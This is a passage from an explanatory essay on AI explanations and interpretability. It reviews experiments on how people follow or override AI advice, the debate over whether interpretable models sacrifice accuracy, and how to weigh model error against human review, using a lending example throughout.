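People who saw the richest display followed 77.4% of the right advice, compared with 67.8% for the plainest display, and overrode 35.4% of the wrong advice, compared with 43.8%. Across the four groups, the difference was statistically significant for right advice (p = .0008) but not for wrong advice (p = .218). It is therefore fairly certain that richer displays led people to accept more right advice, but less certain that they led people to miss more errors.

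The evidence that separate assessments lead people to miss errors is stronger than the evidence that explanations do. When Mishra and colleagues pooled the groups, people overrode 35.8% of wrong advice with separate assessments and 41.9% without them (p = .040). They overrode 37.7% with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that could easily be chance.

Accuracy rose because most of the advice was right. Per 100 decisions with the richest display, people followed right advice about 7.2 more times and overrode wrong advice about 2.1 fewer times, for a net gain of 5.1 right decisions. If the AI had been right in only 40 of those cases and people had changed their behaviour by the same percentages, they would have gained 3.8 right decisions and lost 5.0. The gains and losses would cancel out if the AI were right about 47% of the time. Everyone in the experiment could have been right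 about 75% of the time by always following the advice, but no group's average came close.

Much of the change came from cars where the assessments of the photographs and the specifications agreed. When people could see this agreement, they followed right advice 80.0% of the time instead of 70.8%, and overrode wrong advice 25.0% of the time instead of 37.5%. But Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement was not evidence that the advice was right. Both assessments also came from the same model. A rule fitted to a network could reassure people in a similar way, because it is designed to agree with the network.

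Showing people that the two assessments disagreed made almost no difference. They may not have known how to interpret the disagreement, since each explanation supported its own assessment and none explained why the photographs and the specifications led to different ones.

Explanations can increase agreement with a prediction without being especially persuasive. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict either whether someone earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o supplied predictions, which were right roughly 67% to 76% of the time depending on the dataset and the prompt, and wrote explanations in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

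None of the explanation styles significantly changed people's accuracy. People followed the predictions significantly more often with neutral explanations than with no explanation. They agreed less often with extremely persuasive explanations than with neutral ones, perhaps because they found the persuasive ones unconvincing. When Marusich and colleagues looked at right and wrong predictions separately, they found that explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions as much as with right ones, and sometimes more. They had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main results. The finding is still striking because participants learned after every decision whether they had been right.

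Among people who saw only the predictions, 30.0% were more accurate than the AI. The share was 31.2% with neutral explanations, but 22.5% and 23.8% with the two persuasive styles. These differences could also be due to chance.

### Whether people understand the system

People might catch more errors if explanations taught them how a system works. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested how well 340 people could predict a neural network's output from a decision tree fitted to it, a list of feature weights, or a mixture of the two. The networks classified wines by quality and mushrooms by edibility.

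Rules worked well as long as people could see them. With the tree on screen, people correctly predicted the network's output for 78.7% of mushrooms and 74.8% of wines. When they had to remember the tree, they were right for 63.9% of each. People who had learned weights did about as well from memory as with the weights on screen. They predicted 72.3% of wines correctly from memory, significantly more than people who had learned rules.

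Rawshan and colleagues also asked people to change one feature of a case so that the network would give the opposite answer. A loan applicant faces the same kind of problem when working out how to get approved. For wine, people who had learned rules succeeded 26.8% of the time, compared with 43.6% for those who had learned weights. For mushrooms, the difference was not significant.

These scores measure agreement with the networks, which were only 85.0% accurate on wine and 78.2% on mushrooms. The participants may also have been better than average at reading such explanations, because Rawshan and colleagues screened out 300 others who failed a comprehension test.

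In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when explanations become less faithful. They showed 200 people line charts and asked them to predict how a simulated AI would classify each one. The AI's classification depended on a peak or a dip in one part of the line, and a heatmap showed people where to look. Across four groups, the heatmap's overlap with the right place was 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Baer and colleagues call this overlap the explanation's correctness, but it measures faithfulness.

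| Overlap with the part the AI used | AI's answers that people predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the explanations were almost useless once the overlap fell to 70%. The difference between 100% and 85% overlap was inconclusive. Participants often didn't notice how little they had learned. 40% of people in the 70% group and 37% in the 55% group agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those who had seen fully faithful explanations.

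Faithful explanations did not guarantee understanding either. In the 100% group, 23 of 51 people correctly predicted at least 80% of the AI's answers, while many others scored close to chance. Only 12 of those 23 could say what the AI's answers were based on.

The AI in this experiment was always right, so the experiment can't show how people respond to a faithful explanation of a wrong label. Baer and colleagues propose another experiment that would vary the AI's accuracy and the explanation's faithfulness separately. It would show whether people notice when an explanation, like the nurse's notice, accurately describes bad reasoning.

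### When checking is cheaper than solving

These results make more sense given the effort it takes to check an explanation. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that overreliance is partly a strategic choice. A person can accept the AI's answer, use the explanation to check it, or solve the problem alone. An explanation should reduce overreliance when using it to check the answer takes less effort than solving the problem and the reward is worth that effort.

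We can put rough numbers on the reward. Let q be the chance that the AI is wrong, d the chance that checking lets a person correct an error, and B the payment for a right answer. If checking never leads people to reject a right answer, it is worth

q × d × B

per question. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, q was 40% and B was 10 shekels. A check that corrected half of the errors would be worth 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 = 2 shekels per question. A check that corrected only one error in ten would be worth 0.4 shekels, and many people would reasonably not bother.

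The 2022 experiments directly varied the effort required and the reward for being right. On harder tasks, people used the explanations and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's predictions. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and overreliance rose. Overreliance fell when people were offered a bonus for being right. People were also willing to give up some of their payment for an AI with more understandable explanations.

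Several of the other results fit this account. People recovered from more errors on LSAT questions with an explanation, which they could compare with the argument on the page. Explanations in words were harder to compare with a visual puzzle and did not help. People also caught more errors when they were shown similar plates of food than when they were given lists of ingredients, and differences between two plates are easy to see.

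In other experiments, people had little to check the explanation against. In Marusich and colleagues' study, readers could confirm that a student had missed few classes but not that the student had passed, because the student's record did not include the course result. Mishra and colleagues point out that their explanations described how the AI had judged a car but added no evidence about the car. They connect this to the argument by computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld that explanations are most useful when they let people verify an answer.

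But some results don't fit this account well. The expert explanations of the LSAT questions were also in words, and readers could compare them with the same arguments, yet they raised recovery only from 27.5% to 36.2%, while the language model's explanations raised it to 47.5%. People rated the language model's explanations as clearer, so these may have taken less effort to check. That is plausible, but a supporter of the account could say something similar about almost any explanation that worked.

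Making the AI's evidence easy to check also failed to make explanations useful in a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 208 people eight claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI judged each claim true or false and was wrong about half of them. People could click to open the two documents it had used. One group saw explanations of the AI's verdict, another saw explanations of how certain it was, and a third saw only the verdict and its certainty as a percentage.

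| | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Explanation of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |

The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's verdicts, whether right or wrong, but they led people to read less of the evidence. The documents may already have made checking easy for everyone, so the explanations saved some reading but added little else. Some participants did report that the explanations helped them spot errors in the AI's logic. The experiment also measured something easier than error recovery, because people who rejected a verdict only had to choose "do more research" and did not need to find the right answer.

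Van der Waa and colleagues' rules show that an explanation can be easy to read but hard to check. Anyone who knows that people need more insulin above 26 °C can see at once that a threshold of 31 °C is wrong, but someone who knows the right thresholds hardly needs the system's advice. Participants had to work out the thresholds from practice cases, and the rules did not clearly help them make better decisions.

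A loan officer can confirm the facts in the nurse's notice in a minute, and finding them true may even make the officer more confident in the refusal. But a quick check helps only if it covers the part of the explanation that is wrong. None of these experiments compared how well people catch misread facts with how well they catch exceptions to a rule.

Only the 2022 experiments deliberately varied how much effort checking took. For the other studies, we have to judge how easy an explanation was to check after seeing whether it helped, which makes it too easy to reach a judgment that fits the result. The evidence about errors also comes from few examples. Cohen and colleagues' participants saw four wrong answers on each task, and Warren and colleagues used four wrong verdicts. Different mistakes might have been much easier or harder to catch. Most participants were students or people recruited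 online, who may check less than a doctor or loan officer would, or know less about what to look for.

The experiments that tested wrong advice also used systems that were wrong between a quarter and half of the time. People who see errors that often have good reason to look for them. If an AI is wrong only 2% of the time, the same check that was worth 2 shekels per question is worth 0.02 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.1 shekels. People may then stop checking, and would be more likely to miss the few errors that remain.

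## How much accuracy interpretable models give up

If people miss many of a model's errors even when they can read the reasons for its predictions, the number of errors it makes matters more. A lender that insists on readable rules might be accepting more errors. Statisticians and computer scientists have argued for at least 25 years about whether interpretable models are less accurate.

The statistician Leo Breiman made the classic case for a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in 2001. He wrote that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods", and graded decision trees A+ for interpretability but B for prediction. His alternative, the random forest, combines too many trees for anyone to follow them all.

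Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scoring at Fair Isaac, disagreed. In Hoadley's experience, every model that used between 27 and 36 features did equally well on test data, and a readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman considered this an exception, but Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that it is the norm. When Rudin's team predicted fires and explosions in New York City's manholes, complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features.

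Rudin claims that for most problems with tabular data and noisy labels, some simple model is about as accurate as the best complex one. Tabular data is arranged in rows and columns, like the lender's files, and labels are noisy when cases that look identical in the data can have different outcomes. Simple models here include any that fit on an index card or a sheet of paper. Rudin suspects that Breiman had only linear models and trees grown by CART in mind. CART is a 1984 program that chooses one split at a time and never optimises the tree as a whole.

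### Many models are about equally good

Breiman also noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters describe the same crime differently. Rudin and colleagues use this observation to argue against the trade-off.

Let F be a class of models, such as all decision trees of a certain depth. Let L(f) be the share of training cases that model f gets wrong, let f* be the model in F with the lowest share, and let θ be a small margin. The Rashomon set contains every f in F for which

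L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ.

The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in F that belong to the Rashomon set. Suppose the lender considers 10,000 possible rule lists, and the best one makes wrong predictions for 12% of past borrowers. With a margin of one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every list that makes wrong predictions for 13% or fewer. If 200 lists qualify, the Rashomon ratio is 2%.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the effect with loan data from FICO. The task is to predict default from 23 features of a person's credit history.

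| Model | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% |
| Neural network with 8 layers | 72.2% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% |

The interpretable two-layer additive model groups related features, scores each group and combines the scores. All these accuracies varied by about two or three points between test samples, so the ranking means little. A single decision tree with only seven leaves, and therefore seven possible reasons for a prediction, was also about 72% accurate.

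These models reached similar accuracy in different ways. When Rudin and colleagues scrambled an external risk score, the boosted trees' loss, a measure of error, rose by 18% and the additive model's by 1%. Scrambling a measure of how much of their available credit people were using raised logistic regression's loss by 23% and did not affect the additive model's. Two lenders with equally accurate models could therefore refuse the same applicant for different reasons, and both could describe their models faithfully.

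### How noise enlarges the Rashomon set

Random errors in the labels make models harder to tell apart. Suppose each label flips with probability ρ, independently of everything else. A model that was wrong with probability e is now wrong with probability

e(1 − ρ) + (1 − e)ρ = e + ρ(1 − 2e).

If a fraction ρ of labels flip at random, the difference between any two models' expected error is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ. Suppose the best rule list misclassifies 12% of borrowers and another misclassifies 13.2%. If the Rashomon set includes only models within one percentage point of the best, the second list is outside it. When 10% of labels flip, the error rates become 19.6% and 20.56%, so the gap falls to 0.96 points and the second list is inside the set.

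In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets and counted all the sparse decision trees of depth four in the Rashomon set. On average, the number of trees rose with the noise.

They also describe a longer route from noise to simple models, which runs through the choices of the analyst:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error less stable. A prediction that is wrong with probability e has a variance of e(1 − e), which rises from 0.106 to 0.158 when e goes from 12% to 19.6%.
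2. Training error becomes a poorer guide to error on new cases, because a search through many models will turn up some that fit the noise by luck.
3. The analyst notices this by testing models on data held out from training, and switches to a simpler class. On four datasets, the best depth for a decision tree fell as Semenova and colleagues added noise.
4. Good models make up a larger share of the simpler class. Allowing deeper trees adds some good trees but far more bad ones. Across 19 datasets, the Rashomon ratio fell as the trees or linear models became more complex.

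Semenova and colleagues prove parts of this argument, including the fourth step for decision trees under certain assumptions about the features and leaves. They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to larger Rashomon sets is mostly experimental.

### Why a large set should contain simple models

A Rashomon set could be large and still contain nothing that a person could read. Rudin and colleagues rule this out with a packing argument, which needs a way to measure the distance between two models. We can use the share of borrowers to whom they give different labels. The argument then goes as follows:

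1. Assume that every complex model has a simple model within some distance δ.
2. Draw a ball of radius δ around a complex model. The ball contains all the models within that distance, so it contains at least one simple model.
3. Fit as many separate balls as possible inside the Rashomon set.
4. Each ball contains a different simple model, and all of them are in the Rashomon set. There are therefore at least as many good simple models as there are balls.

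The argument works only if the Rashomon set is large enough to hold at least one ball. Noise helps because models can disagree about noisy cases with little difference in accuracy. Suppose the lender's best neural network and a short rule list disagree about 50 of 1,000 borrowers, each of whom had between a 40% and a 60% chance of repaying. Switching from the better guess to the worse one adds at most 0.2 expected errors per borrower, or 10 in total, so the list is at most one percentage point less accurate than the network. Without noise, if the network were always right, the same 50 disagreements would add 50 errors.

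Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, give another way to see why the ratio matters. If the simple models were a random sample of the complex ones, and 1% of the complex models were good, a sample of 459 simple models would have a 99% chance of including at least one good one, since 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 1%. If only 0.1% were good, it would take about 4,600. They admit that nobody would choose simple models at random, and that an analyst cannot check the key assumption that at least one simple model has nearly the lowest error on new cases.

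### Where the argument fails

The argument doesn't cover problems in which a complicated function determines the labels with little or no noise. Rudin puts image recognition and language in this group, because whether a picture contains a chair is not a matter of chance. Very complex neural networks dominate both fields. But low noise doesn't guarantee a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Almost any method does well on pictures of handwritten digits, for example, because the digits look so different from one another.

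When a simple model is trained to imitate another model, its training labels contain no noise, because the other model's outputs count as the right answers. Rudin and colleagues therefore expect a trade-off between simplicity and fidelity in explaining a model already chosen, even if there is none in fitting a simple model to the original noisy labels. A lender might need hundreds of rules to reproduce its network's predictions closely, but only three to predict repayment about as well as the network does.

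Another weak point is the assumption that every complex model can be closely approximated by a simple one. Rudin and colleagues consider this reasonable, partly because any set of boosted trees is equivalent to a single deeper tree. But that tree may be far too deep to read, and whether a shallow tree approximates it well enough depends on the data.

Even if a good simple model exists, an analyst has to find it. Rudin and colleagues report that CART rarely finds a tree in the Rashomon set, even over many attempts on different samples of the data. Newer programs search for the best tree as a whole, and one of them found the seven-leaf FICO tree in 8.1 seconds. An analyst who tries only CART could easily conclude that readable trees give up more accuracy than they do.

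Some noise comes from events that no model could predict from a borrower's file, such as a later illness, but some comes from mistakes in the records, which can make a real difference between models look smaller. If the lender has recorded 10% of outcomes wrongly, at random, two models that seem to be 1 percentage point apart in accuracy are 1.25 points apart on the true labels. Semenova and colleagues cite estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of labels in real datasets are noisy, and suspect that clerical errors account for some of this.

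### Benchmarks before the newest models

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes a finding by the statistician David Hand, from more than 15 years earlier, that simple models often had over 90% of the predictive power of much more complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. As a rough illustration, suppose that always predicting that a borrower will repay is wrong for 30% of borrowers, and a complex model is wrong for 12%. The complex model removes 18 percentage points of error. A simple model that removes 90% as much would be wrong for 13.8%, or 18 more errors per 1,000 borrowers.

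Most recent comparisons involve generalised additive models. These add up a separate score for each feature, which can rise and fall as the feature changes. The lender could plot the score for time in the job as a curve and see how much the nurse's four months counted against her. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets, training models 68,500 times. They concluded there is "no strict trade-off" for tabular data. That is a fairly weak claim, because it allows for a loss of accuracy on some datasets.

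*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) reviews 143 papers that compared the two kinds of model. Across 430 datasets, neither was consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better on datasets with more cases and more features, although this advantage was smaller in later studies. A lender with a few thousand past borrowers and a dozen facts about each would have little reason to expect a neural network to outperform a generalised additive model.

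An additive model explains its predictions with scores rather than if-then rules. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) included models that produce rules. They tested nine interpretable methods on 137 regression datasets, where the task is to predict a number, and seven on 79 classification datasets with two possible labels. Both groups of methods included ordinary decision trees, and the classification group also included optimal sparse trees, which come from a program that searches for the most accurate small tree.

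The ranking was clear for regression. Explainable boosting machines (a type of additive model) and symbolic regression (which searches for a formula that fits the data) performed best, and decision trees ranked below them. For classification, the methods' results overlapped heavily, and the best one varied from dataset to dataset. Billa and colleagues could not reliably predict which method would perform best from a dataset's characteristics.

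A lender that wants if-then rules to predict who will default should try decision trees before assuming that an additive model will be more accurate. Methods that search explicitly for a sparse model took much longer to train. Billa and colleagues compared interpretable methods only with one another, so their results can't show how much less accurate the best one is than an opaque model.

### Tabular foundation models

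Tabular foundation models, a newer kind of model, have since changed the comparison. They are neural networks that developers train in advance on a huge number of tables, often synthetic ones. A lender can give such a model the files and outcomes of past borrowers, along with the files of new applicants, and it predicts the applicants' outcomes without further training. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report on one such model, says that these models have replaced gradient-boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard benchmarks. Gradient boosting builds many small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and XGBoost is a popular program for it.

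One of these benchmarks, *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), contains 51 datasets (38 classification, 13 regression) chosen from 1,053. It includes only real prediction tasks and excludes data generated by a deterministic function, so it is a reasonable place to test Rudin's claim.

TabArena ranks models by Elo, a rating system best known from chess. A model wins against another when it has the lower error on a dataset. If two models have ratings A and B, the first should win with probability

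1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

A 400-point lead corresponds to winning 91% of the time. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000 by definition.

*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains a table of 99 entries, published at the end of October 2026. The table includes the explainable boosting machine, so readers can compare it directly with opaque models.

| Model | Elo | Expected wins against the tuned boosting machine | Improvability |
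|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, tuned | 949 | 17% | 34.6% |
| Explainable boosting machine, tuned | 1,220 | – | 21.2% |
| XGBoost, tuned | 1,336 | 66% | 18.1% |
| Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model | 1,957 | 99% | 4.4% |

XGBoost's advantage over the boosting machine depends partly on tuning, in which a program tries many settings and keeps the best. With default settings, XGBoost should win only about 53% of the time. Kumo-Tabular wins almost every time without tuning.

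### How large the gaps are

Elo counts wins and ignores their size, so a model that is slightly better on every dataset would get a very high rating. Improvability measures how far a model is from the best method. For each dataset, it is the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than the model's, and the table shows the average over all datasets. A model that was the best on every dataset would score 0%.

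If the best method's error is set to 100, these averages correspond to roughly 105 for Kumo-Tabular, 122 for XGBoost, 127 for the boosting machine and 153 for the linear model. XGBoost's error is about 4% lower than the boosting machine's, and Kumo-Tabular's is about 18% lower. The boosting machine's error is about 17% lower than the linear model's. Choosing a better interpretable model can therefore reduce error about as much as giving up interpretability, which fits Rudin's complaint that Breiman judged simple models by the weakest examples.

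A higher win rate does not always mean a larger reduction in error. On the 13 regression datasets, Kumo-Tabular should beat tuned XGBoost 99.6% of the time, with about 11% lower error. On all 51 datasets, it should win 97% of the time, with about 14% lower error. LimiX-2, another foundation model, has a slightly lower Elo than Kumo-Tabular but a better improvability, at 3.3%.

These figures don't measure how many more labels a model gets wrong. For tasks with two labels, TabArena uses a score called AUC. In the lender's case, this is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen repayer, and the error is 1 minus the AUC. If a boosting machine had an AUC of 0.80, an error 4% lower would raise it to about 0.81, and an error 18% lower would raise it to about 0.84. The number of wrong labels might change by more or less than this, since it also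 depends on the level of risk above which the lender predicts a default.

The averages also give a lot of weight to easy datasets. Reducing an error from 0.02 to 0.01 counts as a 50% improvement, while reducing it from 0.30 to 0.29 counts as 3%. Easy datasets tend to have little noise, which is where Rudin would expect complex models to have an advantage.

The table has no rule lists or single decision trees. The boosting machine is an additive model, so its results show the accuracy lost by using one kind of interpretable model. A lender that wants a short list of rules could lose more accuracy than this, or less if its data resemble FICO's.

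### What is left of the claim

Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent on a multitude of noisy problems", and that the Rashomon effect explains why they can't. The TabArena results are hard to reconcile with the first claim as a general one about tabular data, because one neural network now beats a leading interpretable method on nearly every dataset, and the average difference in error is large enough to matter.

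The results also weaken the inference that many different methods had reached the limit set by noise because they had performed about equally well on tabular data for years. Most of those methods had learned from one dataset at a time, so they could all have fallen short of that limit. Foundation models also use patterns learned from many other tables. Whether a model belongs to the Rashomon set depends on how it compares with the best model in a chosen class, so adding a better model to the class can remove many of the others from the set.

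Rudin's side has several good replies, one of which is that TabArena mixes problems with different amounts of noise, while the theory predicts a small accuracy gap only where noise is high. Separate results for the noisiest datasets would test the theory much better than an overall average. On a problem like FICO's, the gap could still be negligible.

Rudin's side can also argue that a better simple model than the boosting machine may exist, but an undiscovered model is little help to a lender that has to choose one now. The argument about imitation implies that fitting rules to Kumo-Tabular's predictions instead would bring back the trade-off.

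Another reply is that benchmarks are tidier than real work. TabArena splits each dataset at random, whereas a lender learns from past borrowers and predicts future ones, who may behave differently. BeyondArena, a newer benchmark of 142 datasets, includes splits by time and by group, such as predicting for a hospital that was not in the training data. Kumo-Tabular's lead is smaller on BeyondArena's 98 classification datasets, but still large. It should beat a tuned linear model 94% of the time and tuned XGBoost 86%, compared with 99.7% and 97% on TabArena. Prior Labs found that its own model trailed carefully tuned conventional neural networks on the temporal, grouped and very large datasets. Those networks are just as opaque, so this result counts against foundation models more than it favours interpretable ones.

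In Rudin's work on manholes, the power company's engineers could read the logistic regression models and point out problems in the data, and fixing these made the predictions more accurate. This suggests that interpretable models have an advantage that no fixed benchmark can measure. For the lender, adding a missing fact such as the nurse's years in her profession may likewise help more than a better model of the old data.

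I think good additive models usually give up a modest amount of accuracy on tabular data, so "no trade-off" is now too strong a claim for such data in general. There is less evidence for rules. The FICO tree matched the older opaque models, and Billa and colleagues found no consistent disadvantage for trees in classification, but neither comparison included a foundation model.

A lender can measure the accuracy gap on its own data. Rudin and colleagues recommend training opaque models first to get a baseline, then trying to match it with modern interpretable methods. The comparison takes many test cases. Suppose a foundation model and a rule list disagree on 50 of 1,000 borrowers, and the foundation model is right on 30 of those and the rule list on 20. The foundation model is then one percentage point more accurate, but if the two models were equally good, it would lead by at least this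 much by chance about one time in ten.

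## How practitioners choose between interpretability and performance

A lender that has measured the accuracy gap on its own data still has to decide whether readable rules are worth the lost accuracy. In the 1990s, a group of medical researchers faced the same choice, and a wrong prediction could have killed a patient.

### The pneumonia case

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, a network had an AUC (the ranking score used in TabArena) of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. On a second dataset, the network's lead was only about 0.02.

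Another program learned rules, which were less accurate than the network but easy to read. One rule was that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If hospitals had used the rule to decide who could stay at home, they would have withheld the intensive care that had lowered these patients' risk.

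The researchers were sure that the network had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the network without asthma patients. They rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get aggressive treatment, and the network might then have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, because they could correct it by changing a single weight.

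So the rules were not chosen either, and they revealed only part of a problem in the data that all the models shared. Caruana (2017) later reported in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that a newer additive model trained on the old records had also learned that chest pain and heart disease lower the risk, presumably because these patients get care sooner. The rule program had produced no such rules. Caruana believes that the network had learned both patterns, which the researchers would have missed if they had corrected it for asthma and then used it.

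The newer model also removed most of the need to choose between accuracy and readability. It adds up a score for each feature and for some pairs of features. On 14,199 patients it had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. Caruana considers it as accurate as the best of the old networks. In the 1990s the researchers had to give up accuracy for a model they could read, partly because nobody had yet developed a more accurate readable model.

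Test accuracy could not have exposed the asthma problem, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients. Correcting the model to treat asthma as dangerous would even make it less accurate at predicting which test patients died. Caruana points out that an insurer setting aside money for future care would want the original pattern, because it correctly predicts what happens under normal treatment. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen without that treatment, which the records don't show.

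*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes how to make such a repair with software for editing additive models. Its example sets the effect of asthma to zero, a cautious edit, since doctors might want asthma to raise the predicted risk. Another edit smooths the effect of age, because the predicted likelihood of death jumped by 4.89% between the ages of 86 and 87. Caruana warns that deleting asthma from the data would not solve the problem. This is likely because the model could learn much the same pattern from related features in the records, such as wheezing.

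The case is good evidence that readable models help experts find dangerous patterns, but weaker evidence that the researchers made the right choice overall. They never used the network on patients, so nobody knows how many people its better predictions would have saved or how many its hidden patterns would have harmed.

### Adding the reviewers to the comparison

A hospital or lender rarely acts on a model's output without anyone looking at it, so it should compare the whole process, including the people who check the predictions. Let e be the model's error rate, r the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and s the share of its right answers that they spoil by overturning them. The final error rate is

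e(1 − r) + (1 − e)s.

Suppose the lender's rule list is wrong about 12% of applicants and loan officers correct 40% of those errors. An opaque model is wrong about 7%, but the officers correct only 15% of its errors because they can't see its reasons. If they never spoil a right answer, the results are:

| | Error before review | Errors corrected | Error after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule list | 12% | 40% | 7.2% |
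| Opaque model | 7% | 15% | 5.95% |

The opaque model still performs better. For the rule list to do better, officers would have to correct more than 50.4% of its errors. People corrected a smaller share in nearly all of the error-recovery experiments described earlier, though few of those participants were professionals. The required share is much lower when the accuracy gap is small. If a more accurate interpretable model were wrong about 9% of applicants, officers would need to correct only 34% of its errors.

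The assumption that officers never overturn a right answer is also optimistic. They correct so few of the opaque model's errors that overturning 1.2% of its right answers would make the final result worse than no review. With the rule list, they could overturn about 5% of the right answers before review did more harm than good.

The used-car experiment shows how large s can be. The AI's advice was wrong 25% of the time. With the richest display, people overrode 35.4% of the wrong advice (r), but also 22.6% of the right advice (s). The formula gives an error rate of 0.25 × 0.646 + 0.75 × 0.226 = 33.1%, which matches the experiment. Slightly more than half of the final errors came from people overriding right advice. A lender that wants to know whether readable rules help its officers therefore has to measure both r and s for each model it is considering.

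Some errors also do more harm than others. Of the rule list's 120 errors per 1,000 applicants, 35 are wrongful refusals and 85 are missed defaults. Suppose the opaque model's 70 errors are 40 wrongful refusals and 30 missed defaults, and officers correct both kinds at the same rate.

| After review, per 1,000 applicants | Wrongful refusals | Missed defaults | Cost if a missed default counts five times as much | Cost if a wrongful refusal counts five times as much |
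|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule list | 21 | 51 | 276 | 156 |
| Opaque model | 34 | 25.5 | 161.5 | 195.5 |

A lender that mainly fears unpaid loans should choose the opaque model, while someone who mainly cares about people like the nurse should choose the rule list, even though it makes more errors. The two could agree on every number in the table except how serious each kind of error is.

The formula also leaves out what happens after the decision. An applicant who knows the reason can appeal. If the nurse learns that four months in her job counted against her, she can reply that she has been a nurse for ten years. An auditor can read the list and ask why a condition is there. The lender can also repair the list, which lowers e for every later applicant, whereas an officer's correction helps only one. If the lender started recording years in a profession and this cut the list's error rate from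 12% to 9%, the error after review would fall from 7.2% to 5.4%, below the opaque model's. The lender might use the new fact to improve the opaque model too, but with that model it would be less likely to discover that the fact was missing.

People may also value a reason for its own sake, even if it corrects no errors. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, connects explanations with procedural justice, the idea that people deserve a fair process as well as a good outcome. An error rate doesn't measure this benefit, so someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for it.

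### Which measure of accuracy, and which kind of understanding

Ramachandram and colleagues advise practitioners to use an interpretable model "whenever performance requirements allow". They add that low-stakes applications may not need one. Practitioners still have to decide what performance the task requires, and the answer can depend on how they measure it.

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared models on two public policy problems. One was to predict which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail, so that schools could offer them tutoring. The other was to predict which of 21,613 houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could inspect them. Bell and colleagues assumed that schools and assessors could handle only 25% of cases, so a natural measure is precision at 25%, the share of correct predictions among the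 quarter of cases the model ranks highest.

| Problem and model | Accuracy | Precision at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Students, best opaque model | 89% | 77% |
| Students, best interpretable model | 88% | 77% |
| Houses, best opaque model | 89% | 85% |
| Houses, best interpretable model | 88% | 78% |

(For houses, the interpretable model with the best accuracy was logistic regression, and the one with the best precision was a decision tree.)

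The accuracy gap was one percentage point on both problems. But assessors who inspected 250 of 1,000 houses would find about 18 more above the threshold using the best opaque model than using the decision tree. An agency that looked only at overall accuracy could underestimate what it would lose by choosing the tree. The loss also depended on which opaque model the tree was compared with, since a random forest had the same precision on houses as the tree.

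Bell and colleagues removed some information from their models for reasons other than readability. Postcodes were the most important features in their early housing models, but the researchers dropped them, partly because postcodes in the United States are strongly correlated with race.

They then tested whether people understood the interpretable models better, using 168 people who worked in education and 168 in property. Each person saw one opaque and one interpretable model, predicted the output for a student or a house, and named the model's most important feature. Overall, people did no better with the interpretable models on either task, and found them more confusing. With decision trees, people often named the feature at the top of the tree, even when another feature mattered more.

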